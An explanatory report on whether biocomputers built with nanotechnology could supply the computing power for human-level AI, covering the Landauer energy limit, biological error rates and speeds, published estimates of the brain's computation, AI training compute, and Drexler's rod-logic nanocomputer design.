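# Biocomputers made with nanotechnology, and whether they could supply enough computing power for human-level AI

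## What a biocomputer is and what nanotechnology adds

A biocomputer is a device that computes with biological molecules, cells or tissue, or with parts made from them. Since the 1980s, scientists and forecasters have proposed biocomputers that use proteins, DNA, living cells or neurons, and some expected these machines to match or far exceed the human brain's computing power. Nearly all of these proposals involve nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre), because proteins and DNA strands are a few nanometres across.

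An AI able to do the intellectual work of a capable person would need some number of calculations every second, and published estimates of that number differ by many factors of ten. The question for AI is roughly whether a flask of DNA, a dish of neurons, or a computer built by proteins could carry out that many without using an impractical amount of energy or making so many mistakes that the answer is unusable.

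*Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999), a book about microscopic medical robots, distinguished three classes of biocomputer: biochemical, biomechanical and bioelectronic. All three use natural organic materials, so a biocomputer might assemble itself, or an organism might grow it.

In a biochemical computer, the amount of some substance carries the signal. Freitas describes a scheme by Tom Knight of MIT in which a protein counts as a 1 while the cell is making it and as a 0 while another protein blocks its production. If either of two proteins can block a third, the cell makes the third only when both of the others are absent. This is the logical function NOR, and engineers can build any other logical function from NOR gates.

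A biomechanical computer represents information by shape or position. Freitas considers two speculative designs. One uses sliding rods of bone mineral laid down by engineered bone cells, and the other uses scaffold-bound enzymes that must change shape twice before they switch off. The bioelectronic class covers anything that uses electrical signals, including living neurons and electronic parts held in a framework of DNA or protein. The classes overlap somewhat, as Freitas describes the neuron as bioelectronic and adds in brackets that it is also biochemical.

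### Biology that computes and biology that builds

In most of these examples the biological part does the computing. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, instead proposed that engineers design proteins to serve as tools, which would then build a second generation of machines, including computers, from tougher, non-protein materials. This is the root of molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build products by placing molecules with atomic precision. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* describes the result as an alternative to or replacement for biotechnology, rather than an extension of it.

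Some proposals combine biological and non-biological parts. By the time Freitas wrote, researchers had already used DNA as a scaffold for silver wires about 100 nanometres thick. In a circuit made that way, DNA would position the parts and metal would carry the current.

A computer that uses proteins to compute can run no faster than protein chemistry allows. If proteins are instead used to build the computer, their speed affects how long construction takes but not how fast the finished machine runs. Drexler's range of plausible device speeds shows how much faster than an enzyme such a machine could be: about 10^-6 seconds for one cycle of a fast enzyme, 10^-13 seconds for a collision between molecules, and 10^-16 seconds for an electron to cross from one atom to the next. Building a computer this way first requires making the proteins that will build it.

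### The biology the proposals rely on

DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides, each carrying one of four bases, A, C, G or T. A binds to T and C binds to G, so two strands stick together firmly only if their sequences pair base for base. Chemists can order strands with almost any short sequence, so they can choose in advance which strands will bind to each other in a test tube, and most DNA computing relies on this.

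Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which cells use 20 types. A cell first copies a gene from DNA into RNA, a related molecule. A ribosome, the structure that builds proteins, then reads the RNA three bases at a time and adds one amino acid to the chain for each triplet. The finished chain folds into a shape that determines what the protein does. Enzymes are proteins that speed up a particular chemical reaction and can be reused because the reaction leaves them unchanged. One of them, DNA polymerase, reads a base on an existing strand, binds the matching nucleotide from the surrounding fluid and attaches it to a new strand. *Entropy Involved in Fidelity of DNA Replication* likens this to a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape.

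Most of this work runs on ATP, a small molecule that releases energy when it splits. A neuron uses ATP mainly to pump charged atoms (ions) across its outer membrane. When the voltage across the membrane passes a threshold, protein pores called ion channels open, ions flow through, and a brief electrical pulse travels down the cell. At a synapse, the junction with the next neuron, the pulse usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire.

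### What counts as an operation

An operation is one elementary step of computation, but what counts as a step varies greatly between devices. In a DNA computer it may be the joining of two strands, while in a logic circuit it is one gate changing its output. The usual unit for AI is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as multiplying 3.71 by 0.52, which takes a chip hundreds or thousands of gate operations. So unless the operation is defined, a claim of 10^15 operations per second could describe a machine as fast as a good AI chip or one that is a thousand or more times slower.

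### The least energy a computation can cost

One energy limit applies to all of these machines, whatever they are made of. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Landauer asked what happens physically when a computer resets a bit, setting it to 1 regardless of what it held before.

He pictured the bit as a particle that can rest in either of two hollows, left for 0 and right for 1. Suppose the operator wants to reset the bit to 1. If the particle is known to be on the left, a careful push takes it over the hump, and the operator can recover all the energy on the way down. If it is already on the right, it needs no push. But a computer applies the same routine whatever the data, and no single frictionless push can bring the particle to the right from both starting points. If that motion were run backwards, one starting condition would have to lead to two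 different outcomes, which is impossible under the laws of mechanics. The reset therefore needs friction, which produces heat.

The amount follows from entropy, S = k ln W, where W is the number of states the system could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree. Before the reset the bit could be in two states and afterwards in one, so W halves and the entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at temperature T that means heat of at least

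Q = kT ln 2.

At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits, so a one-watt machine can erase at most that many per second.

The limit applies to erasing information, not to computing as such. Landauer thought machines that never erase anything would be useless because they would fill up with intermediate results. *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*, by the physicist Charles Bennett, argues that any deterministic computation can run as a sequence of reversible steps if it may keep a copy of its input, and that the reversible version need not take much more time or memory. Suitable hardware could then, in principle, dissipate less than kT ln 2 per step.

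*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) puts the energy use of electronic computers at a billion times the Landauer limit. Cells come much closer to the limit at some tasks. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) treats building a protein as writing a string in a 20-letter alphabet, for which the theoretical minimum energy is kT ln 20 per letter. A ribosome uses four ATP per amino acid, about 26 times that minimum. Copying DNA uses twelve ATP per nucleotide, about 165 times the minimum for a four-letter alphabet.

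These figures are a large part of the appeal of biocomputers, but they describe copying strings, and it isn't obvious that they apply to more general computation. The same paper cites estimates that synapses run at 10^5 to 10^8 times the Landauer limit. A whole neuron uses even more energy. Freitas gives about 10^10 kT per firing, and he concluded that computers made of cultured neurons would offer few advantages. *Proteinoid Computing on Olivine Substrates* gives a similar figure, around 10^-10 joules. The comparison is somewhat unfair to neurons, since a firing neuron combines signals from many others, which is much more than flipping a bit. How unfair it is depends on how many operations each firing counts as.

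### Errors

Heat also causes errors, because molecules jostle constantly at room temperature and can knock a molecular switch into the wrong position. In Landauer's model, a switch that loses energy E as it settles has a chance of roughly e^(-E/kT) of staying in the wrong state. An error rate of one in a million therefore requires a loss of at least 14 kT per switching, and one in 10^11 requires about 25 kT. Other faults, such as not waiting long enough for the switch to settle, cause additional errors.

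Cells get around this partly by proofreading. *A DNA-centered explanation of the DNA polymerase translocation mechanism* models DNA copying without proofreading and arrives at one error in 10^4 to 10^6 nucleotides. Drexler cites a final rate in some cells of about one in 10^11. He explains that the final rate is roughly the raw rate times the fraction of errors that proofreading misses. On these numbers, proofreading would have to miss only one error in 10^5 to 10^7.

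A computer without such checks soon becomes unreliable. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error and depends on the step before, a chain of 10,000 steps finishes without an error only 37% of the time.

### Slow steps, and very many of them

At least parts of biology do well on energy use, but biology does less well on speed. The table lists natural rates from Freitas, along with his figures for gene switching and DNA joining. The last row gives the clock speed of an ordinary silicon chip.

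| Process | Steps per second | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Cell switching a set of genes | about 0.001 | 15 minutes |
| Enzyme joining two DNA strands | about 1 | 1 second |
| Neuron firing | 5 to 100 | 10 to 200 milliseconds |
| Ribosome adding an amino acid | about 15 | 67 milliseconds |
| Enzyme copying DNA into RNA | about 40 | 25 milliseconds |
| Enzyme copying DNA | about 800 | 1.25 milliseconds |
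| Synapse | about 1,000 | 1 millisecond |
| Ion channel opening or closing | about 10,000 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Silicon chip clock | about 10^9 | 1 nanosecond |

This slowness arises partly because molecules in water have to drift to where they are needed. The time to drift a distance x is about x²/2D, where D measures how readily the molecule diffuses. Freitas calculated a time of 0.3 milliseconds for an optimistic protein logic gate about a quarter of a micrometre wide, which allows a few thousand steps per second at best. If the DNA sits in the cell's nucleus and the proteins work outside it, the rate falls to between one step a second and one every ten seconds. The bone-mineral rods are an exception, at about a nanosecond per switch, though that figure comes only from a calculation.

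So every proposal in which biology does the computing depends on parallelism, meaning many operations at once. Producing 10^9 steps per second takes about 1.25 million DNA-copying enzymes, or ten million neurons firing 100 times a second. A test tube holds vastly more molecules than that. But chips also run thousands of arithmetic circuits in parallel, so the molecules have to make up for that as well as for the chips' faster clock speed.

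Running more molecules in parallel cannot shorten the step time, which is how long one operation takes before another that needs its result can begin. It therefore cannot speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the last. A silicon chip at one step per nanosecond finishes a million such steps in a millisecond. The same calculation takes 21 minutes at the pace of DNA copying and almost 12 days at the pace of DNA joining, which is one second per step.

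Whether this rules out human-level AI depends on how long the chains of dependent steps need to be, and the brain is decent evidence that they can be short. A person can recognise a face in half a second, which allows for at most 500 synapses in a row at a millisecond each, so the rest of the work must happen in parallel. Slow parts can evidently support intelligence if there are enough of them and they are connected in the right way.

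Headline figures for operations per second tend to exclude the time it takes to enter data and read out answers. *Molecular Computing Machines* points out that in early DNA computing the "computer" consisted of the molecules, the laboratory equipment and the staff who operated it. A reaction may take a second while a technician needs hours to prepare the strands and read the result.

Many researchers in the field have goals other than raw speed. *Bringing DNA Computers to Life* acknowledges that electronics can switch billions of times a second, but sees promise in molecular computers because they can take biological molecules as input and release others as output. One could perhaps act as a tiny "doctor" inside a cell, detecting a disease and responding with a drug. Such a device could be very useful with only a few logic gates. An AI that reads and writes text on a biocomputer would have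 to convert its input into molecules or electrical pulses and convert its output back into text.

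## How much computing power human-level AI is thought to need

The human brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence, so most estimates start from how much computing the brain does. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) puts the requirement at 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP per second and notes that other methods give results from 10^12 to 10^17. The range is this wide mainly because nobody knows how much of the brain's activity a computer would have to reproduce.

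### Counting signals at synapses

The simplest approach is to count the signals that pass between neurons. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied four numbers:

10^11 neurons × 5 × 10^3 synapses per neuron × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom rounded this to 10^17 operations per second. The product is strictly a number of bits per second, but he counted handling one bit as one operation.

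He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise, which makes many of the counted signals redundant. He also considered that if the exact timing of signals matters, tracking them to the nearest millisecond, rather than the nearest ten milliseconds, would multiply the count by ten. He did not raise his estimate to allow for this because his other inputs already seemed too high.

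The firing rate is probably the weakest input to Bostrom's estimate. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith finds an average of 0.1 to 1 firings per second most plausible. At that rate, the estimate falls to between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15.

### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec avoided counting synapses. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did something similar. The retina reports on about a million patches of the image, roughly ten times a second, and each report indicates an edge or a movement. A program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

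10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec's estimate works out at 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but his figure is for very efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons at once without imitating each one. Bostrom warned that unless researchers can work out such shortcuts for separate pieces of brain, they may have to build a whole artificial brain before they learn which shortcuts work.

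The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of scaling factor. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that he first arrived at 10^12 by comparing switching in the brain with switching in circuits. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

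A more basic objection is that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Carlsmith points out that it can also anticipate movement, signal that something expected has failed to appear, and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output in more detail seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second for the retina alone, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives these figures little weight, because they depend on how the networks scale to a full retina and the networks may use more computation than necessary. Still, the figures suggest Moravec's number could be far too low.

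### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He looked for a rate of computation that would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain performs, given the right software. The smallest sufficient rate might be lower, since a design more efficient than the brain's might need less computation.

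The method he trusts most, which he calls the mechanistic method, estimates the cost of modelling the brain's parts. A process inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only if it changes the signals that neuron sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out most of the chemistry. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), breaks the calculation into two main parts:

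- **Synapses.** With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 firings per second, about 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP each, that comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.
- **Neurons deciding whether to fire.** There are 10^11 of them, and at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second each, the total is again 10^13 to 10^17.

Learning requires additional computation, but many of the processes involved are slow, and Carlsmith thinks the same range plausibly covers them. He notes that the range could still be too low. For example, one detailed neural-network model of a single neuron might imply about 10^21 FLOP per second for the brain. The range could also be too high, because neurons are noisy and often redundant, and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch. He finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing.

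Like Moravec's method, the functional method finds an artificial system that matches some part of the brain and scales up. Carlsmith applies it to the retina and to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP per second at ten images a second. His middle case assumes that fully human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP per second, and that the task would occupy 1% of the visual cortex, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 10^12 by those fractions gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second for the whole brain. Other inputs widen the range to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17. He describes the inputs as "very made-up", so the agreement between the functional and mechanistic ranges is only weak support for the mechanistic one.

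A third approach starts from the brain's energy use of about 20 watts, which at the Landauer limit is enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every FLOP erased just one bit, an ordinary computer using that much power could do at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second, and the way chips currently multiply numbers lowers the ceiling to about 10^19. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed this kind of limit, but he does not treat it as strict, because the brain may not work through FLOPs and reversible computation could in principle avoid most of the erasure.

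The last method is based on communication, or how much information the brain can move around. Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain is no better at this than a V100, a chip that does about 10^14 FLOP per second. The research group AI Impacts treated each signal crossing a synapse as one step through a network, looked at how much arithmetic supercomputers do for each such step, and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate.

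Overall, he thinks that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10^21. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist, that experts disagree, and that the ones he spoke to may lean towards lower numbers. A central guess of 10^15 seems reasonable, but it would not be very surprising if it were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

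### Do molecules inside neurons compute as well?

All these estimates treat the neuron or the synapse as the basic unit of computation. If the molecules inside each neuron also do useful computation, the total computing power needed could be far higher.

Thagard (2002), in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, argues that molecular processes contribute to the brain's computation. A typical cell contains about a billion proteins, and many of them act as switches that turn on or off when an enzyme attaches a phosphate group. Hormones and other chemicals also let neurons influence cells they aren't directly connected to. Counting every protein in the brain as a small processor, and assuming each hormone-releasing neuron can influence a million others, Thagard estimates that the brain performs around 10^23 calculations per second.

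Thagard multiplies a billion proteins by 100 billion neurons and gets 10^17, but the answer is 10^20. His total seems to be 10^17 multiplied by a million, in which case the corrected figure would be 10^26. A more serious problem is that the calculation leaves out how often a protein switches or a hormone signal arrives. His examples include synapses that take seconds to act and signalling molecules whose effects last for hours or days.

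An even larger number comes from a theory developed by the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose. It concerns microtubules, hollow tubes of a protein called tubulin that help give cells their shape. Hameroff and Penrose propose that tubulin molecules process information and take part in quantum computation. *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe* (2001) gives the count as

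10^11 neurons × 10^7 tubulins per neuron × 10^9 switches per second = 10^27 operations per second.

The same article gives 10^18 for synapses, using a rate of 1,000 signals per second.

The factor of 10^9 comes from models in which tubulin changes shape within nanoseconds. The observed movements the article lists are much slower. Microtubules vibrate 100 to 650 times a second, and kinks travel along them at about 2,000 tubulin units per second. These may not be the relevant movements, but they don't support a rate of a billion per second.

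Both totals are hard to reconcile with the brain's power supply of 20 watts. If each operation erased one bit, 10^27 operations per second would take at least 2.9 million watts, and even Thagard's uncorrected 10^23 would take nearly 290 watts. Defenders could answer that the operations are reversible, as quantum operations are until someone reads the result, but they would then have to show how reversible operations could happen in a warm, wet cell.

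Many scientists doubt the microtubule theory for other reasons. An interviewer for the Brain Preservation Foundation summarised the conventional view, in which microtubules organise the cell, carry materials around it and help it divide. *On the quantum theory of consciousness*, published in Mapping Ignorance, objects that Hameroff and Penrose changed which part of the microtubule does the quantum computing to escape contrary evidence. Bostrom considered the quantum claim implausible and left it out of his estimate.

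It also isn't clear that counting switching molecules measures intelligence. According to the 2001 article, nearly all cells contain about 10^7 tubulins, so by its method a single liver cell would perform 10^16 operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure for the whole brain.

Thagard's weaker claim, that chemistry affects thinking, is much easier to defend. Caffeine and alcohol change how well people solve problems, and he describes patients who make poor decisions after brain damage cuts the links between regions for reasoning and emotion. But a process can strongly affect thinking and still take little computation to model. A simulation might need only one number for the level of a hormone that reaches a million neurons. Suppose it tracked 1,000 chemical quantities in every neuron and spent 10 FLOP updating each of them once a second. For 10^11 neurons, this would take 10^11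 × 1,000 × 10, or 10^15 FLOP per second, which is well inside Carlsmith's range.

Carlsmith similarly replies that, compared with ordinary signalling between neurons, the other mechanisms are slower, less precise in where they act, less common, or less clearly relevant to performance. In a forum discussion of *No software/hardware separation in the brain*, its author concedes that the case for each mechanism is tenuous but argues that, with so many candidates, one of them probably matters. A commenter answers that the author must also show that the mechanisms that matter take a lot of computing power to simulate. This seems to be the main open question, and neither Thagard's count nor the microtubule count settles it.

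### Running a mind and training one

Everything so far concerns running a mind that already exists. Present AI systems also have to be trained, which means adjusting the numbers, or weights, stored in a neural network using a vast set of examples. Training can take far more computation than a single use. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

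In 1998, Moravec expected that large computers at a factory would do the learning once and then copy the results into many robots with smaller processors. Animals, he noted, each have to learn for themselves. Copying makes an expensive training run worthwhile, and it is easy when the result is a file of numbers.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. It bases this estimate on the number of chips and the length of the training run. When developers disclose too little for that method, Epoch AI sometimes infers the figure from test scores. When it checked the test-score method against known cases, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Grok 3, released by the company xAI in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP. As of September 2026, the largest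 known training run Epoch AI lists is the one for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Models newer than Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, may well have used more training compute. Epoch finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace has continued since Grok 4's release, the largest training runs of late 2026 would use a few times 10^27 operations, though this is only an extrapolation.

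A machine that met Carlsmith's central guess exactly would take a very long time to do such a run:

5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ 10^15 FLOP per second = 5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 16,000 years.

Training GPT-4 would take the same 10^15 FLOP-per-second machine about 670 years. Training Grok 4 would take about 160 years even at 10^17 FLOP per second. Finishing in 100 days would require nearly 6 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 58,000 of the 10^15 machines working together. A biocomputer with the power of one brain might therefore be able to run a human-level AI but be too slow to train one in a practical amount of time by current methods.

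Other methods may be able to produce human-level AI with less computation than current ones. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second would use about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years, roughly one five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4. People learn a great deal in that time, although they start with a brain that evolution has already shaped. A biocomputer that learned as efficiently as a child would need much less than 10^26 FLOP, but researchers would first have to work out how to build one.

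### Memory, communication and step time

Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory and communication are good enough to keep every arithmetic unit busy, but often they aren't. For example, Nvidia's B200 AI chip can do 9 × 10^15 FLOP per second on 4-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. That is nine times Carlsmith's central guess, though at very low precision. The chip can read 8 × 10^12 bytes per second from its memory. Each byte holds two 4-bit numbers, so it can fetch only 1.6 × 10^13 of them per second.

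When a language model writes for a single user, it typically has to fetch each weight again for every word or piece of a word, and it uses the weight for only about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Under those conditions the B200 performs about 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP per second, less than 1% of its rated speed. Companies recover much of the lost speed by serving many users at once, so that each weight they fetch is used for all of them.

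The amount of memory matters as well as its speed. Moravec assumed that each of the brain's 10^14 synapses stores about one byte, or 10^14 bytes in total. The B200 holds 180 gigabytes, so it would take about 560 of them to store that much, even though one chip's rated speed is 90 times what Moravec thought the brain needed. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that had too little memory. Storing the strengths of all the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

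Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index that rates chips for running AI by memory and communication between chips, as well as FLOP per second. By this index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Communication could be an even bigger obstacle for molecules in a flask. In a brain or a chip, a fixed connection carries each result to the part that uses it. Molecules drifting in a liquid have no such connections, so 10^15 reactions per second would be of little use unless each product could reach the right reaction partner among all the other molecules.

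The time each step takes is a separate limit. A hypothetical neural network with 100 layers would have to run them in order, because each layer needs the result of the one before. If each layer took one second, as a step does with the enzyme that joins DNA strands, the network would need at least 100 seconds per word and more than a day to write a page or two. If each layer took a millisecond, as a step does at a synapse, it could write ten words a second.

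Training has the same difficulty, because each adjustment to the weights builds on the last. A run of a million adjustments, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through the 100 layers, would involve 2 × 10^8 consecutive steps. That would take over six years at one second per step, or a little over two days at a millisecond per step. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, but few developers would wait six years for a model that newer methods would probably have overtaken.

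### The reference lines

This report compares the proposals that follow with four figures. The first three are estimates of the computation per second needed to run a human-level AI, and the last is an estimate of the total computation needed to train one.

| Reference line | Where it comes from | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 operations per second | Moravec | Efficient programs can stand in for groups of about a thousand neurons |
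| 10^15 operations per second | Carlsmith, central guess | Fairly simple models of neurons and synapses are enough |
| 10^17 operations per second | Bostrom, and the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | Nearly every signal counts, or neurons need detailed models |
| 10^26 FLOP in total | Between Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 | Training works much as it did for those two models |

The training line is the least certain measure of the computing power human-level AI would need, because it records only how much developers used to train particular models.

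The first three lines are also based on fairly large operations. Moravec counts computer instructions, Carlsmith counts FLOPs, and Bostrom counts each time a synapse handles one bit. Designers of DNA and cell circuits usually count single logic gates. A FLOP takes hundreds or thousands of gate operations, so a machine made of such gates would have to perform roughly 10^17 to 10^18 gate operations per second to reach the 10^15 line.

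## Atomically precise nanocomputers reached through protein engineering

Drexler hoped to use proteins to help build a computer from rigid parts, perhaps of a diamond-like material, with nearly every atom in its planned position. Calculations suggest that such a computer could perform 10^15 operations per second in a cube narrower than most human hairs. But the factory needed to make the parts doesn't exist, so most of the debate is about whether anyone could build one.

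### From designed proteins to harder machines

The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1959 that ordinary machines could build smaller machines, which could build smaller ones still, down to the scale of molecules. Drexler pointed out in 1981 that chipmakers had also worked from large to small. Chipmakers handled atoms in bulk, so irregularities in the material mattered more as their devices shrank. Drexler wanted to start at the molecular scale with proteins, because cells already build them with their atoms in a specified arrangement.

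The obvious obstacle in 1981 was that chemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold from its amino acid sequence. Drexler argued that engineers didn't need to, because they could choose sequences that were unusually stable and easy to predict. Natural proteins, by contrast, evolve to fold reliably enough, whether or not a chemist could predict their shape, and random mutations tend to wear away any extra stability. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences, so even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, 10^600 of them would. Engineers would still have to find these sequences, but early results were encouraging, even though nobody could yet predict natural folds in general. In a 1988 note, Drexler reported that chemists had designed a small protein, alpha-4, with a stability of 22 kilocalories per mole, against 4 to 9 for natural proteins of similar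 size.

Drexler then matched the parts of cells to the parts of ordinary machines. A bacterium's tail has a rotary motor and a drive shaft, muscle proteins pull, and a single chemical bond can act as a bearing that supports about 10^-9 newtons. He argued that engineers could use parts like these to build arms that hold two molecules in the right position to react. Such arms could target one bond in a large molecule by its location. In ordinary chemistry, molecules meet by chance, so changing only that bond requires a reaction that leaves all the similar bonds alone.

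Protein arms would need water and moderate temperatures. Second-generation machines, made of compact materials with strong bonds in all three dimensions, could work in a vacuum with molecules that water would destroy. In 1986 Drexler named such a machine an assembler. Freitas and Merkle compare it to an industrial robot that holds molecules instead of car parts. According to Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, by 2004 Drexler and a co-author favoured desktop factories over microscopic machines that copy themselves.

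Drexler thought a sceptic would have to claim that people will never design proteins, that proteins cannot form complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build things from materials harder than protein. People can now design proteins, and cells contain many protein machines. The third claim is much more difficult to dismiss, because no known cell builds anything like a diamond gear.

His 1981 estimate of computing power was deliberately cautious. He assumed that a cube 0.1 micrometres wide, containing about 10^8 atoms, could store a bit or perform one logic operation, and also pass signals to its neighbours. A cubic centimetre could hold 10^15 of these cubes. His later design packs gates about 16,000 times more densely.

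### How rod logic computes

The later design, called rod logic, is a mechanical computer made of sliding rods. Freitas considered it perhaps the best-characterised design for a mechanical nanocomputer. Each rod is about a nanometre wide and has knobs along its length. A rod can represent 0 in its resting position and 1 when it has slid forward.

A NOR gate can be built from two input rods that cross an output rod at right angles. When either input rod slides forward, it puts a knob in the output rod's way. A clock mechanism then pulls on the output rod, which can move only if neither input rod has moved, so the output is 1 only when both inputs are 0. Freitas illustrates a NAND gate, which uses the same kind of blocking and is as versatile as NOR. One crossing takes up about 16 cubic nanometres.

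A register, which stores one bit, works much like the particle and two hollows in Landauer's model. A ball rests on one side of a barrier or the other. To reset it to 0, the machine lowers the barrier so that the ball can move freely between the sides, and a rod on a spring pushes the ball to the 0 side. Erasing the bit this way turns about kT ln 2 of work into heat. To write a 1, another rod pushes the ball against the spring to the 1 side before the barrier rises. The machine can recover the energy of that push when it pulls the spring rod back.

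Drexler's benchmark design has 10^6 gates, 10^5 rods and 10^4 registers in a cube about 400 nanometres wide. It would perform about 10^9 operations per second and use about 60 nanowatts. Each gate loses only 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per cycle, less than a two-hundredth of the Landauer limit. This breaks no physical law, because a gate erases nothing if its output rod slides back before the inputs change. The registers do erase bits. If each register erases one bit per cycle, they must use at least

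10^4 registers × 10^9 cycles per second × 2.87 × 10^-21 joules = 29 nanowatts.

The gates use another 13 nanowatts, so the two together account for most of the total. Freitas also reports that the computer scientist Ralph Merkle suggested nearly reversible operation could cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold if the clock ran more slowly.

### Size, heat and memory at the brain's scale

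One benchmark unit falls far short of any estimate of the brain's computing power, but a million of them would reach 10^15 operations per second. At 60 nanowatts each, they would use 60 milliwatts in total, and they would fill a cube 40 micrometres wide, 100 times the width of a single unit. The brain uses more than 300 times as much power.

The table repeats this calculation for the other reference lines. It assumes solid blocks of processors, with no room for cooling, long-distance wiring or extra memory.

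| Target | Units needed | Power | Width of cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 per second (Moravec) | 10^5 | 6 milliwatts | 0.02 millimetres |
| 10^15 per second (Carlsmith) | 10^6 | 60 milliwatts | 0.04 millimetres |
| 10^17 per second (Bostrom) | 10^8 | 6 watts | 0.19 millimetres |
| 10^26 FLOP in 100 days (training) | 1.2 × 10^10 | 700 watts | 0.9 millimetres |

Freitas counts 10^9 operations per second as about a gigaflop, and elsewhere he calls the operations instructions, so his figures are roughly comparable with the reference lines. Even if each FLOP took ten instructions, a machine at Carlsmith's line would use only 0.6 watts and fit in a cube about 0.09 millimetres wide.

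Heat becomes a problem in larger blocks, because heat output grows with volume, while the surface through which the heat escapes grows more slowly. Rod logic gives off about 10^12 watts per cubic metre, so a cubic centimetre would produce a megawatt and a litre would produce a gigawatt, as much as a large power station. The training machine in the table would have to lose about 1.4 × 10^8 watts per square metre of surface, around twice what the Sun's surface radiates.

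In Drexler's design, a refrigerant would run through branching channels inside the block at nearly the speed of sound. Spacing the processors out would be simpler. They would still give off 700 watts in total, but ordinary cooling could probably handle that in a one-litre box. However, signals would have further to travel. A mechanical signal moves through diamond at about 10^4 metres per second, so it takes 10 microseconds, or 10,000 clock cycles, to cross 10 centimetres. A spread-out machine would probably need wires or light for its long connections, and the benchmark figures don't include the energy or volume of those connections.

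The benchmark also includes little memory. A million units would have 10^10 registers and could store about 1.25 gigabytes, while Moravec estimates that the brain's synapses store 10^14 bytes. Memory made of rods would hold about 10^7 bits per cubic micrometre, according to Freitas. At that density, storing 10^14 bytes would take a cube about 0.43 millimetres wide, with 1,250 times the volume of the processors. A more speculative memory tape, which would store data in the atoms attached to a long molecule, could hold a thousand times as much in the same space.

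Heat and memory could make a brain-scale machine many times larger than the 40-micrometre cube, but it would still be tiny, so neither seems a serious objection to the design.

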